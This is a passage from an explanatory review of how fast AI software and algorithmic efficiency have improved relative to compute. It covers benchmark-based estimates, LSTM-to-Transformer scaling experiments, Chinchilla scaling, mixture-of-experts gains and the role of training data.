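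These shares depend heavily on which two models are compared. Software gets 41% of the credit for the progress from the 2012 network to one from 2016, but only 5% for the progress from a 2018 model to GPT-2 a year later. In the formula, software improves only as time passes, so if two models came out a year apart and the second is much larger, scaling will get most of the credit.

Software's share has fallen over time, but faster growth in compute is enough to explain this without any slowdown in software. According to Epoch AI's summary, compute began to grow much faster around 2018. Ho and colleagues tested whether the rate of software progress had changed by estimating separate rates before and after various dates between 2016 and 2020. Progress was slightly faster after each date, though the difference was pronounced only for 2017, and their data were too sparse to detect small changes.

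### Estimates based on many benchmarks

Loss on old collections of text is a narrow measure, and most newer benchmarks become too easy within a year or two. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore combined 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale. They assumed that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty. Many models were scored on several of the same benchmarks, so a statistical fit can place every model and benchmark on the scale, even models with no benchmark in common. The best models gained about 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 (0.56 units).

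They then used a simple formula for the relationship between capability and training compute:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k measures how much capability rises with compute, and b measures software quality. Estimating k requires models that differ in compute but not in software, so the estimate came from three families of Meta's Llama models, each family trained with one recipe at several sizes. The average k was 0.168. Among the best models not distilled from others, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

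This estimate is very sensitive to k. If extra compute helps less than Ho, Denain and colleagues assumed, more of the observed progress must have come from software. With the value from the Llama 2 family alone, the gain is 4× a year, and with the value from Llama 3.1 it is 20×. The researchers found the Llama 3.1 value suspicious but had no strong reason to exclude it.

They also tried other methods on the same data:

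- Estimating k from all models with known compute, instead of from single families, gave 2.7× to 3.5× a year. This probably overstates the effect of compute, because newer models tend to have both more compute and better software.
- Comparing models of nearly equal capability directly gave a median of about 10× a year, but the individual results ranged from 2× to 400×.
- A single regression on compute and release date gave 20× a year, with a 95% interval from 7× to 40×. Compute and software improve together over time, so a regression like this has trouble separating them.

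Aaron Scher estimated software progress in 2025 by tracking the compute needed to reach a fixed score. His estimates have a median of 16× a year, and his overall guess is 20×, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×. Epoch AI's Ho includes these estimates in a review of the evidence, where his own best guess is 10× a year, including post-training, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. He admits that his guess might vary from day to day.

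Ho's comparison of GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, two models with about the same training compute, gives a lower figure of 2× to 5× a year. It uses the relationship between pre-training compute and MMLU scores among OpenAI's non-reasoning GPT models to estimate how much compute the older approach would need to match gpt-oss-20b, then converts the gain to an annual rate over the time between the two releases. Over five years, those rates compound to 32-fold and about 3,000-fold, so the total gain is uncertain by a factor of about 100 even for models with similar training compute. The estimate also relies on a single exam-style test.

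Ho considers progress of "several times per year" likely because different approaches all support that rate. Their agreement is evidence for it, but weaker evidence than if the estimates were independent, because many of them draw on the same limited public data.

### Catching up and advancing the frontier

Estimates that hold a score fixed measure catch-up progress, which is the fall in compute needed to reach a capability that some model already has. Progress at the frontier, which means producing a model more capable than any before it, can proceed at a very different speed. A developer who is catching up knows that the goal is achievable and can train on the outputs of a model that has reached it. The first model to reach a score may also have used far more compute than necessary, because its developer wanted the best possible result and had little reason to limit compute. So a developer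 might match last year's best model with a twentieth of the compute without knowing how to make next year's best model 20 times more efficient.

In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) collected scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of language models, for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used a regression to relate each score to the model's training compute, release period and developer. The release period captures progress that all developers share, the developer captures a company's own techniques, or "secret sauce", and the remaining variation is specific to the model.

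The paper attributes 80–90% of performance differences at the frontier to training compute. Its main comparison is between Llama 2 70B, the best model in the first period, which scored 30.2%, and GPT-4.5, which scored 84.6% and used about 5,000 times more compute. The score rose by 2.5 in log-odds, a scale that allows for the difficulty of gaining points near 0% and 100%. Growth in compute alone would have raised it by 2.9. Shared progress added 0.7 and company techniques 0.3, but model-specific factors took away 1.3, because GPT-4.5 is less efficient relative to OpenAI's other models than Llama 2 70B is relative to Meta's.

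The figure of 1.3 warrants caution because OpenAI did not publish GPT-4.5's training compute, and Mertens and colleagues used an outside estimate of about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. If that estimate is too high, GPT-4.5 will look less efficient than it is. With a tenth of that compute and the same regression, scaling would account for about 2.1 of the 2.5 points. Scaling would still be the main cause of the improvement, but it would no longer account for more than the whole of it.

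The regression also assumes that ten times more compute adds the same 0.79 log-odds for every model. For only the 61 largest models from major developers, Mertens and colleagues found 0.47. At that rate, a 5,000-fold increase in compute accounts for about 1.7 of the 2.5 points. Their formula for converting shared progress into compute would give a gain of roughly 50-fold, instead of the 7.5-fold they report for all models. The sample is small, but these models are the most relevant to the frontier, so the 80–90% figure is less certain than it looks.

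Compute explains much less of the variation in scores behind the frontier. Across all 809 models, it accounts for 32%, developers for 14%, and shared progress for a small part, while nearly half is specific to individual models. Mertens and colleagues also tracked the smallest model that could score 15% on MMLU-Pro after correcting for guesses. Among major developers, the compute needed fell 50-fold, from Google's Flan-UL2 to Nvidia's Minitron 4B, with shared progress and company techniques contributing about equally. With small developers included, it fell close to 8,000-fold. These figures exclude the training compute of any larger model that a small model learned from.

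### Why fast software progress and a large share for compute are compatible

The annual gains in training efficiency from the main estimates are:

| Source | Models | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image classifiers, 2012–2019 | 1.7× | none given |
| *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* | Image classifiers | 2.5× | 1.4× to 8× |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Language models, 2012–2023 | about 3× | 1.8× to 5.3×, later 1.5× to 64× |
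| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Models on 38 benchmarks | 6× | 1× to 50× |
| Scher, from Epoch AI's review | Mostly language models | 20× | 2× to 200× |
| Anson Ho's guess, from Epoch AI | Language models, including post-training | 10× | 2× to 50× |

Software can improve 3× a year while compute still explains most of the progress, because software's share of progress depends on both its own rate of improvement and how fast compute grew over the same period.

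Training compute for the largest models grows 5× a year, according to Bengio and colleagues. If software improves 3× a year, effective compute grows 15× a year. Measured in doublings, 59% of that growth comes from compute and 41% from software. If training compute then stopped growing and software kept its pace, software's share would rise to 100% even though software was improving no faster than before. A small share for software in the past therefore doesn't show that progress would nearly stop without more compute. This calculation doesn't show whether software could keep its pace if compute stopped growing.

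Both claims appear in the results of Mertens and colleagues. The shared gain they found was 7.5-fold over roughly 19 months, measured from the middle of the first period to the middle of the last. That is about 3.6× a year, slightly faster than the 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues. The gain looks small only when compared with a 5,000-fold increase in compute. The annual rate is a rough average because nearly all the gain came between the first and second periods and almost none between the second and third.

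Earlier work by Hernandez and Brown also found that compute contributed more than software. Between 2012 and 2018, the compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold (about 18 doublings), while software efficiency improved 25-fold (fewer than 5 doublings).

### When better developers use more compute, or less

The formula in Ho et al. (2024) gives all models published on the same date the same software quality. In *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025), Parker Whitfill objects that some developers have better methods than others and decide how much compute to use after seeing how good their methods are. Software quality and compute are therefore probably correlated even among models from the same year, and a regression that ignores this will give a biased estimate of the value of compute.

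Suppose, as a simplified example, that capability rises by one point whenever effective compute grows tenfold. In a given year, a large laboratory uses 100 times as much compute as a small one, and its software is 10 times better. Its effective compute is therefore 1,000 times as large, and its model is three points ahead. A researcher who sees only the 100-fold difference in compute will conclude that each tenfold increase in compute is worth 1.5 points.

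The next year, everyone uses 10 times more compute and has software that is 10 times better, so capability rises by two points. The researcher, who assumes that each tenfold increase adds 1.5 points, attributes 1.5 points to compute and only 0.5 to software. At that rate, 0.5 points corresponds to a software gain of about 2×, although the true gain was 10×.

If the large laboratory's software is 10 times worse than the small one's, its model is only one point ahead, and the researcher concludes that a tenfold increase in compute adds half a point. The next year's rise of two points then looks like a 1,000× software gain.

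The estimates are too low if better developers use more compute, and too high if they use less. Epoch AI's Ho accepts that the bias could go in either direction and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower than his 2024 paper estimated. The compute needed for a given level of performance would then halve every six years instead of every eight months, which is slow enough to reverse most conclusions about the importance of software. But the true rate would be slower than the estimate only if better developers use less compute.

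Either pattern is plausible. A developer with good methods may find it easier to raise money for chips, and its methods make large training runs more worthwhile. A developer with few chips has a stronger reason to work on efficiency. Mertens and colleagues found a weak tendency for developers of larger models to be less efficient, but it was not statistically significant. They did find large differences between developers. DeepSeek was about 2.3 times more efficient than a typical small developer, and Microsoft about 60 times. Even within one company, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency made 41 times better use of compute than those at the 10th. These differences support Whitfill's premise that software quality varies widely, but they don't show the direction of the bias.

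The later studies deal with part of the problem. Mertens and colleagues allow for lasting differences between companies, but not for differences between one company's models. Ho, Denain and colleagues estimate the value of compute within families of models that share a training recipe. This avoids comparing developers at that step, but it makes their result depend on three families from one company.

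### Trained for the test, and trained in secret

Developers can also raise benchmark scores by training for particular tests without making a model much more useful, which would make software progress look faster than it is. Ho, Denain and colleagues checked for this by comparing benchmarks that major developers had publicly reported with benchmarks that none of them had. Models did 0.12 units better on the reported ones, on a scale where the frontier rises 0.55 units a year. The difference was not statistically significant. This is mildly reassuring, but the comparison would not detect a developer improving scores on both groups by training on exam-like problems in general.

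When Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis on difficult mathematics problems, the shared gain rose from 7.5-fold to 11-fold, and the efficiency gap between models at the 90th and 10th percentiles grew from 41-fold to 186-fold. They suggest that some developers may have targeted mathematics. Better mathematical ability is a real improvement, but it would be a mistake to apply the rate of progress in mathematics to abilities that developers haven't targeted.

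Post-training is harder to include because developers publish little about how much compute it takes. The 2024 study by Ho and colleagues covers only pre-training. Studies that use benchmark scores capture some of the benefits of post-training, but often lack data on the compute it used. Mertens and colleagues excluded ten reasoning models because they had no data on how much compute those models use while reasoning. With those models included, compute was still the largest cause of progress at the frontier, but its share was smaller. Their main result therefore applies to non-reasoning models, which no longer lead the field.

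All of these estimates are difficult to update without published figures for training compute. Mertens and colleagues' data end in March 2025, and the most capable models in Ho, Denain and colleagues' study are from later that year. Unless developers disclose their training compute, a study of 2026 frontier models would have to rely on outside estimates of the kind that makes GPT-4.5 so hard to interpret. A tenfold error in one such estimate is as large as a year of software progress on Anson Ho's best guess.

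It is also unclear where the gains in the higher estimates come from. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2, so a gain of 10× a year would make it about a million times more efficient. Epoch AI's Ho finds that hard to believe, because the two models have fairly similar designs. He suspects that much of the gain comes from better data, along with a few design changes that Gundlach and colleagues found to save more compute in larger models.

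## Better architectures and recipes, and why their gains grow with scale

Estimates from published models show that the compute needed for a given result has fallen quickly, but not which changes caused the fall. Researchers can investigate this with an ablation, an experiment that removes one component of a training method, or swaps in an older version, and measures how much more compute the model then needs. Gundlach and colleagues ran ablations on several of the main changes to language models between 2012 and 2023. Most of these changes reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 2 in small models. The big exception was the switch from the LSTM, an older type of network, to the Transformer, whose advantage grew as training compute increased.

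### From LSTMs to Transformers

A long short-term memory network (LSTM) reads text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. After each token, it updates its memory, a set of numbers whose size is fixed. It can use earlier text to predict the next word only through what this memory retains. Because the network must process tokens in order, a passage of 1,000 tokens takes 1,000 consecutive steps, which leaves idle much of a chip that can do many calculations at once.

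The Transformer, which Ashish Vaswani and colleagues introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), replaces the running memory with attention. For each token, the network calculates a query, a key and a value, each of which is a list of numbers. It compares the token's query with the key of every earlier token to give each of those tokens a weight, then adds up their values in proportion to the weights. In a sentence that starts "The boxes that she left on the table", the network can draw directly on "boxes" when choosing between "was" and "were".

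During training, a Transformer can process all the tokens in a passage at once, which uses chips more fully. But the number of comparisons between tokens grows with the square of the passage's length, so a passage twice as long needs four times as many. A FLOP count includes these comparisons but doesn't reflect the fuller use of chips, so the Transformer's advantage in training time can be larger than its advantage in FLOP.

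Developers have since changed many of the Transformer's details. Attention by itself ignores word order, so the original design added a pattern of sine and cosine waves to mark each token's position. The later rotary encoding rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on its position, so the comparison between two tokens depends on the distance between them. Normalisation rescales the numbers inside the network so that they don't grow or shrink out of control. The original Transformer normalised after each block of calculations, and later ones normalise before it. Activation functions, which let a network represent more than straight-line relationships, have changed too. Most developers now use a version of Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size separately for each parameter, instead of the simpler stochastic gradient descent (SGD).

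### Small gains in small models

Gundlach and colleagues tested these changes on a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. They measured the compute needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest loss that every version could reach.

| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Normalising before each block instead of after | 1.87× |
| SGD to AdamW, a version of Adam | 1.67× |
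| Sine-wave to rotary position encoding | 1.44× |
| GeLU to SwiGLU activation function | 1.17× |
| LayerNorm to RMSNorm, a simpler normalisation | 1.09× |
| Different learning rate schedules | less than 1.05× |

Other researchers have found somewhat different values. For rotary encoding, *Rethinking LLM Advancement* reports a gain of 1.7×, while an earlier test by Stella Biderman and colleagues found 1.1× to 1.3×. Gundlach and colleagues, who trained on passages of only 128 tokens, expect this gain to depend on text length.

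Multiplying the individual gains overstates the total. When Gundlach and colleagues reverted four of the components together, they expected a 3.55-fold difference and found 1.33-fold. For the whole move from an LSTM to a modern Transformer, multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7-fold, but they measured 7.9-fold. They compare reverting a single component to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The car would probably run worse than a real Model T because its other parts weren't designed for that engine, so the test would exaggerate how much better modern engines are.

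The size of the shortfall depends on how it is measured. The figures of 1.33 and 7.9 come from curves fitted to models of many sizes. Individual training runs give 2.7 and 5.9, which puts the combined gain from the four Transformer changes much closer to the product of their separate gains. Either way, the total gain from everything tested is below 10-fold.

They then added estimates from other research for improvements they couldn't easily test: 2× for mixture-of-experts designs, about 3× for better datasets and about 1.6× for better ways of splitting text into tokens. These bring the total gain to about 76-fold. The 22,000-fold gain from Ho and colleagues' 2024 study is about 290 times as large.

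### How a better method pulls further ahead

To see whether larger models would close this gap, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes, from 1.6 million parameters to 20.5 million for LSTMs and 29 million for Transformers. They also built an early-style Transformer without the main changes made after 2017. For each type, they subtracted the floor of 1.9 from the loss and fitted a scaling law to what remained, the reducible loss:

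- LSTM: 39.7 / C^0.067
- Early-style Transformer: 74.9 / C^0.089
- Modern Transformer: 86.2 / C^0.093

Small differences in the exponents have large effects. Ten times more compute removes about 14% of the LSTM's reducible loss and about 19% of the modern Transformer's. Halving the reducible loss takes about 31,000 times more compute with an LSTM and about 1,700 times more with a modern Transformer.

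Some algebra shows what this does to the compute-equivalent gain. Suppose the old method's reducible loss is A / C^a and the new one's is B / C^b. The new method matches the old one's result with compute C / f, where f is the gain. Setting the two losses equal gives

A / C^a = B / (C / f)^b

and solving for f gives

f(C) = (A / B)^(1/b) × C^(1 − a/b)

If the exponents are equal, the power of C is zero and the gain is the same at every scale, but if b is larger than a, the gain grows with compute. For the LSTM and the early-style Transformer, a/b is about 0.75, so the gain grows as C^0.25. Ten thousand times more compute therefore makes the gain ten times larger, without any new invention.

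In this formula, C is the compute used by the old method. If C instead stands for the new method's compute, the gain grows faster, as C^(b/a − 1), and ten thousand times more compute makes it about 22 times larger. According to the fitted curves, an early-style Transformer could match an LSTM trained with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP using about 230 times less compute, but an LSTM would need roughly 1,300 times more compute to match an early-style Transformer trained with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. The second figure is larger because that comparison is at a much lower loss, where the LSTM is further behind.

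In the experiments, the modern Transformer was 7.9 times more efficient than the LSTM at a reducible loss of 3.4 and 29 times more efficient at 2.5. The figure of 29 seems to rely partly on extrapolation, because the LSTM's fitted curve reaches 2.5 at about 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, while the largest LSTM run used about 10¹⁷ by the usual approximation (6 × parameters × tokens). Extending the curves to 2017 compute levels gives a gain of about 77-fold, close to the 60-fold that Ho and colleagues attributed to the switch from LSTMs to Transformers.

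The changes made after 2017 and the choice between Adam and SGD each had almost no effect on the exponent. Earlier studies disagree on whether architecture can change the exponent. Several found similar exponents for different architectures, but Droppo and Elibol (2021) found that, in speech modelling, Transformers improved faster with scale than LSTMs.

### How to divide compute between parameters and data

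A developer with a fixed amount of compute can train a large model on little text or a smaller one on more. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) recommended using most of any extra compute to make the model larger. With ten times the compute, its rule gives about 5.4 times as many parameters but only 1.9 times as much text. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann et al., 2022) corrected this, finding that parameters and text should grow at about the same rate, so ten times the compute should roughly triple each. Researchers call this "Chinchilla scaling", after the model Hoffmann's team trained to test it.

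Later studies attributed Kaplan and colleagues' error to using small models, leaving some parameters out of the count, and giving every model the same length of warm-up at the start of training. This error has little effect near the sizes used to derive the rule but grows as developers extrapolate beyond them. At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the Kaplan rule gives about 50 billion parameters and 43 billion tokens, while Chinchilla scaling gives about 6 billion parameters and 370 billion tokens, according to the formulas Gundlach and colleagues use.

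They calculated how much compute the correction saves, assuming Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law holds. The gain is only about 1.1-fold at 10¹⁸ FLOP but 3.7-fold at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, and the same formula gives about 18-fold at 10²⁴ FLOP. The correction changed neither the network nor the optimiser, and it would have been barely noticeable in small models.

Steven Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, suggests that the error lasted until 2022 partly because it made little difference until training runs became very large, and because finding it took many expensive runs. Gundlach and colleagues say they don't know how closely developers followed the Kaplan rule, so 3.7-fold is what the correction would have saved a developer who followed it.

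### Extrapolating to 2023

Gundlach and colleagues combine these results to estimate the total gain at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a notable model in 2023. Switching from LSTMs to Transformers that follow the Kaplan rule gives a 352-fold gain, the Chinchilla correction 3.7-fold and everything else 2.6-fold. Multiplied together, these come to about 3,360-fold, or 2.1× a year from 2012 to 2023. They divide the credit using logarithms, so a 100-fold gain counts twice as much as a 10-fold one. The Transformer accounts for 72% of the gain, and together with the Chinchilla correction it accounts for 88%.

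The total is still 6.5 times smaller than Ho and colleagues' estimate of 22,000-fold. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data, better tokenisation, many small improvements they didn't test, or errors in their exponents could explain the gap. They estimate that for small models, at 10¹⁶ FLOP, algorithms may have improved only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement that Moore's law would give over ten years.

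These figures extrapolate from small experiments by about five orders of magnitude. Epoch AI's Ho largely accepts the argument but calls the extrapolation heroic for that reason. The rate at which the gains grow might change at larger scales. He also notes that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by algorithms whose gains depend on scale.

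Gundlach and colleagues tested how much the result depends on the gap between the LSTM and Transformer exponents. They held the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP at its measured value and made the gap 25% smaller or larger, which produced total gains from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The Transformer and the Chinchilla correction accounted for most of the gain in every case. The conclusion that a few scale-dependent changes dominate is therefore more robust than the 3,360-fold estimate, although it still assumes that the fitted curves hold far beyond the range of the experiments.

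The total gain has also changed between versions of the paper. Gundlach and colleagues' ICML 2026 abstract gives 6,930-fold for the same period, about twice the current figure. The share from the two scale-dependent changes has barely moved. In its summary of an earlier version, MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the paper, put that share at 91% at 2025 levels of compute.

The comparison may also favour Transformers because researchers have spent years learning how to scale them and have done much less of this work for LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues tuned the learning rates of both, but they acknowledge that better settings could narrow the gap or even change the exponents. Researchers similarly long considered SGD much worse than Adam for training Transformers, until later work found settings that nearly closed the gap. On the other hand, passages of 128 tokens probably favour the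 LSTM, since its fixed memory has less to hold. It's unclear which bias is larger.

### The same models, two rates of progress

If gains grow with compute, the measured rate of software progress depends on which old method researchers use for comparison. Suppose a developer trains the same type of Transformer every year, each time with 4.1 times as much compute as the year before, the growth rate Gundlach and colleagues use for notable models. With a/b at 0.75, the developer's gain over an LSTM grows by about 60% a year, but there is no gain over the previous year's Transformer because the method is the same.

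Gundlach and colleagues give a similar example, which assumes that mixture-of-experts models are always twice as efficient as ordinary Transformers. Efficiency then rises by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but not at all relative to an ordinary Transformer.

The gain over the LSTM is real, because matching the new models with LSTMs would take an increasing amount of extra compute each year. But nobody is planning to do that. A developer forecasting next year's progress needs to know how much next year's method will improve on the current one, and a high rate of progress relative to an LSTM doesn't show that.

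Byrnes argues that this effect explains most of the rapid progress that Epoch AI's researchers measured. A commenter on his post objected that their data contain many models from after 2018, trained at different dates with different amounts of compute, so a statistical model could show no progress if later models were no better than earlier ones with the same compute. This objection would hold if all the models were Transformers trained in the same way, but the data go back to 2012 and include the switch from LSTMs to Transformers. A formula with the same exponents for every model can't represent two methods that improve with compute at different rates, so some of the growing difference between them may appear as progress over time.

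### Mixture of experts

A mixture-of-experts model replaces some of the ordinary layers in a Transformer with many smaller networks, called experts. For each token, a router selects a few experts to use. The model can therefore have a very large number of parameters but use only a small fraction of them, called the active parameters, for any one token. An ordinary, or "dense", model uses all its parameters for every token. DeepSeekMoE has 16 billion parameters but uses only 2.8 billion per token, and it performs about as well as a dense model with 7 billion.

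Gundlach and colleagues did not test this design but assumed a constant gain of 2×, based on earlier research. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) argues that the true gain is larger and grows with compute, citing one estimate of 7× at 10²² FLOP and another of 20× at 10²⁰. These estimates come from different designs and baselines, so they can't be read as points on one curve.

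The 7× estimate comes from *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025), for which Tian, Chen and colleagues trained more than 300 models at Ant Group, a Chinese technology company. They found that for a fixed mixture-of-experts design, the gain over a dense model rises with compute as a power law. The gain also rises as the model uses a smaller share of its experts for each token. To check their formula, they trained a mixture-of-experts model with 17.5 billion parameters, of which 0.85 billion were active, and a dense model with 6.1 billion, both on the same trillion tokens. The mixture-of-experts model reached a slightly lower loss with less than a seventh of the compute. This is direct evidence of a large gain at a realistic size, though one pair of models can't confirm how the gain grows with compute.

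Aidan Clark and colleagues concluded in 2022 that mixture-of-experts models are more efficient than dense models only up to a certain size, but they had trained all their models on the same amount of text. In *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (2025), Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues varied the amount of text as well, in more than 280 experiments, and found that the compute savings increase with scale. With the same compute, the best mixture-of-experts model has fewer active parameters than the best dense model and trains on more text. For example, by their formula, the best dense model for 10²² FLOP has 18.8 billion parameters and trains on 89 billion tokens, while the best model with 32 experts has 12.2 billion active parameters and trains on 137 billion tokens. So whether the gain grows with scale depends partly on having enough text.

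It also depends on memory, which has to hold all the experts even when most are idle. For a training budget of 10²³ FLOP, Ludziejewski and colleagues calculated that a dense model was best if it had to fit in the 24 gigabytes of a consumer graphics card. With 80 gigabytes, 8 experts were best, and with 640 gigabytes, 32 or more were.

Theory gives some reason to doubt that the gain from mixture-of-experts models keeps growing with scale. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) derives the same scaling exponents for these models as for dense ones when model size means active parameters, and it examines when adding experts mainly changes the constants in the scaling law. If only the constants change, the gain is the same at every scale. The experiments with larger models are better evidence of what happens in practice, but they cover a limited range.

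If the gain does grow, most of Gundlach and colleagues' argument becomes stronger. Counting their factor of 2 as scale-dependent instead of constant would raise the scale-dependent share from 88% to about 97%. But their example of zero progress relative to dense Transformers would become weaker, because the gain over a dense model would rise every year.

### Compute-dependent and compute-independent advances

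*Rethinking LLM Advancement*, by Sanderson and colleagues, reaches a similar view of large advances using published results. It calls an advance compute-dependent if it helps little or does harm at low compute but helps a lot at high compute, and compute-independent if it helps by a similar amount at both. It classifies the Transformer (20× to 50×), mixture of experts (7× to 11×) and sparse attention (4.8× to 7×) as compute-dependent. Sparse attention compares each token with only some of the earlier ones. The paper classifies rotary encoding and layer normalisation, at about 1.7× each, as compute-independent.

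Some of these figures are rough. The Transformer's gain comes from the original 2017 paper, in which one model beat the best earlier system for translating English to German using 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, compared with the earlier system's 7.7 × 10¹⁹. The upper figure for mixture of experts comes from comparing the chip-hours used to train DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B, which also differed in their chips and in many other ways.

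Sanderson and colleagues also trained small models, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters, for 50,000 steps each. In the smaller model, sparse attention had a gain of only 0.52×, so it needed almost twice as much compute as the baseline. In the larger model, the gain was 0.96×. Multi-query attention, which mainly saves memory when a finished model is used, rose from 0.67× to 0.93×. These results fit the idea that the benefits appear with scale, though neither method beat the baseline at either size.

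However, the reported losses and gains for the larger model are inconsistent. Both methods ended with a lower loss than the baseline, so by the paper's definition their gains should be at least 1×. If the losses are right, the benefit of scale was larger than reported.

The compute-independent methods didn't give constant gains either. Layer normalisation, rotary encoding and FlashAttention together gave a 3.5× gain in the smaller model but only 1.8× in the larger one. Their benefits might shrink with scale, and the drop might also reflect the short training runs, since a full run of the larger model takes about 600,000 steps. Comparing two models that differ in size by a factor of about 2 isn't enough to tell, and labels such as "compute-independent" are better read as rough descriptions than as measured properties.

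Henry Josephson, one of the researchers, went further in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, writing that the largest advances had needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. The paper supports this less clearly, because it classifies advances by the scale at which they are most useful and acknowledges that researchers may often first identify compute-dependent advances in small experiments.

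### Progress since the Transformer

Byrnes tried to estimate how much the core learning method has improved since 2018, excluding the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction. He counted architectures, optimisers and tokenisers, but left out data, post-training, methods for handling long texts and optimisations for particular chips. He allows 2× to 3× for mixture of experts, less than 1.5× for the smaller changes that Gundlach and colleagues examined, and another 2× for more recent methods they didn't test. Together these multiply to somewhat less than 10×, or about 30% a year.

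This estimate is informal, and Byrnes says he is not an expert in training language models. He first estimated 3× to 5×, then raised the figure after commenters listed methods he had missed, many of them from the Chinese models DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2. One commenter put the gain from a single new optimiser, Muon, at about 2×. A member of Gundlach's team replied that the paper deliberately omits these methods because it covers only the period up to mid-2023. The paper is therefore weak evidence about how fast algorithms have improved since then.

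To check his estimate, Byrnes looked at nanochat, a small language model by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. It matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests and costs about $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. Byrnes suggests that this 600-fold reduction could consist of 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from better learning algorithms, 2.5× from fitting the software to the hardware and 8× from better data. He chose these factors to fit the total, so the example shows that his estimate is possible but doesn't confirm it.

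Byrnes's estimate may well be too low. If mixture of experts gives a 7× gain at large scale instead of 3×, his total would more than double. But even a 30-fold improvement since 2018 would be far less than the 6,500-fold that 3× a year would produce over eight years. If progress has been that fast, most of it must have come from older inventions helping more at larger scales, or from improvements outside the core learning method, such as better training data.

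## Better data, synthetic data and learning from other models

Most pre-training text comes from the web, often from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Its raw files contain layout code, menus, advertisements, spam and many duplicate documents. Developers first extract the readable text and remove duplicates. They then apply simple rules, such as dropping pages that repeat the same lines, and often use a classifier, a small trained model that scores how closely a document resembles text they consider good. They also decide how to mix sources such as web pages, computer code and scientific papers.

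Filtering can discard almost all of the text in a web crawl. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) applied several published filters to a sample of Common Crawl. Keeping only English text left 28% of the sample. The rules used to build the RefinedWeb dataset left 13%, and adding deduplication and a quality classifier left 2.1%.

Developers also create data that isn't on the web. They pay specialists, such as doctors and people with PhDs, to write questions and worked answers. Surge AI, which supplies this kind of work, had revenue of over $1 billion as of August 2025, according to Epoch AI's Ho, and OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including practice environments for reinforcement learning.

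Models can also write training text, called synthetic data. A model might turn a web page into a tutorial or invent exercises with solutions. This is hard to separate from distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher model's outputs, because a model that rewrites a page can add things it learned elsewhere.

### The argument that algorithmic progress is mostly data progress

In 2025 Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argued that most of what forecasters call "algorithmic progress" comes from better data. Epoch AI's Ho thinks Millidge makes the best argument for this view.

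Millidge compares Meta's Llama 2, released in 2023, with Alibaba's Qwen3, released in 2025. Their architectures and training setups are almost the same, but Qwen3 performs far better. He credits its data, which are more plentiful and much closer to benchmark tasks. He also expects that a model as large as GPT-4 but trained on data like GPT-3's would do substantially worse than GPT-4 on every benchmark. Developers probably never trained such a model, so the benefit of better data is easy to mistake for a benefit of scale.

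His analogy is the Flynn effect, the rise in average IQ scores over the 20th century. Newer models were trained on large amounts of mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, while older ones were trained mostly on random web pages. Llama 2 may well answer questions about obscure forum posts from 2008 better than Qwen3, but benchmarks don't cover that material.

The comparison between Llama 2 and Qwen3 doesn't isolate data quality, because Qwen3 was also trained on more text. That takes more compute, so some of its advantage comes from scale. Millidge says he is arguing from experience and doesn't present detailed evidence. Spending on expert data shows that developers expect it to help, but not how much compute it saves. Ho is only partly convinced, because some studies that try to exclude distilled models and synthetic data still find very fast software progress.

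Millidge's argument also explains fast progress on benchmarks better than it explains the gain of about 3× a year that Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes expects better data to improve benchmark scores and practical usefulness more than the ability to predict ordinary text. The 2024 estimate comes from loss on Wikipedia articles and other fixed collections of text, and practice at exam questions would do little to lower that loss.

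Millidge suggested testing this directly by training models with an old recipe and a new one, each on both old and new data, with the same compute.

### Old and new recipes on old and new data

An experiment published in 2026 came close to this test. The experimenters chose one public model recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes ranged from GPT-2's to the one for OLMo 2, an openly documented model. The collections ranged from OpenWebText, a roughly 9-billion-token imitation of GPT-2's training data, to UltraFineWeb, whose creators trained a classifier to predict which documents would improve a model.

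They trained models with combinations of recipes and collections at five compute budgets, from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP. For each budget, they looked for the best way to split compute between parameters and tokens. They compared the models by average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice. They could not use loss on the training text, because each collection is different and some text is easier to predict.

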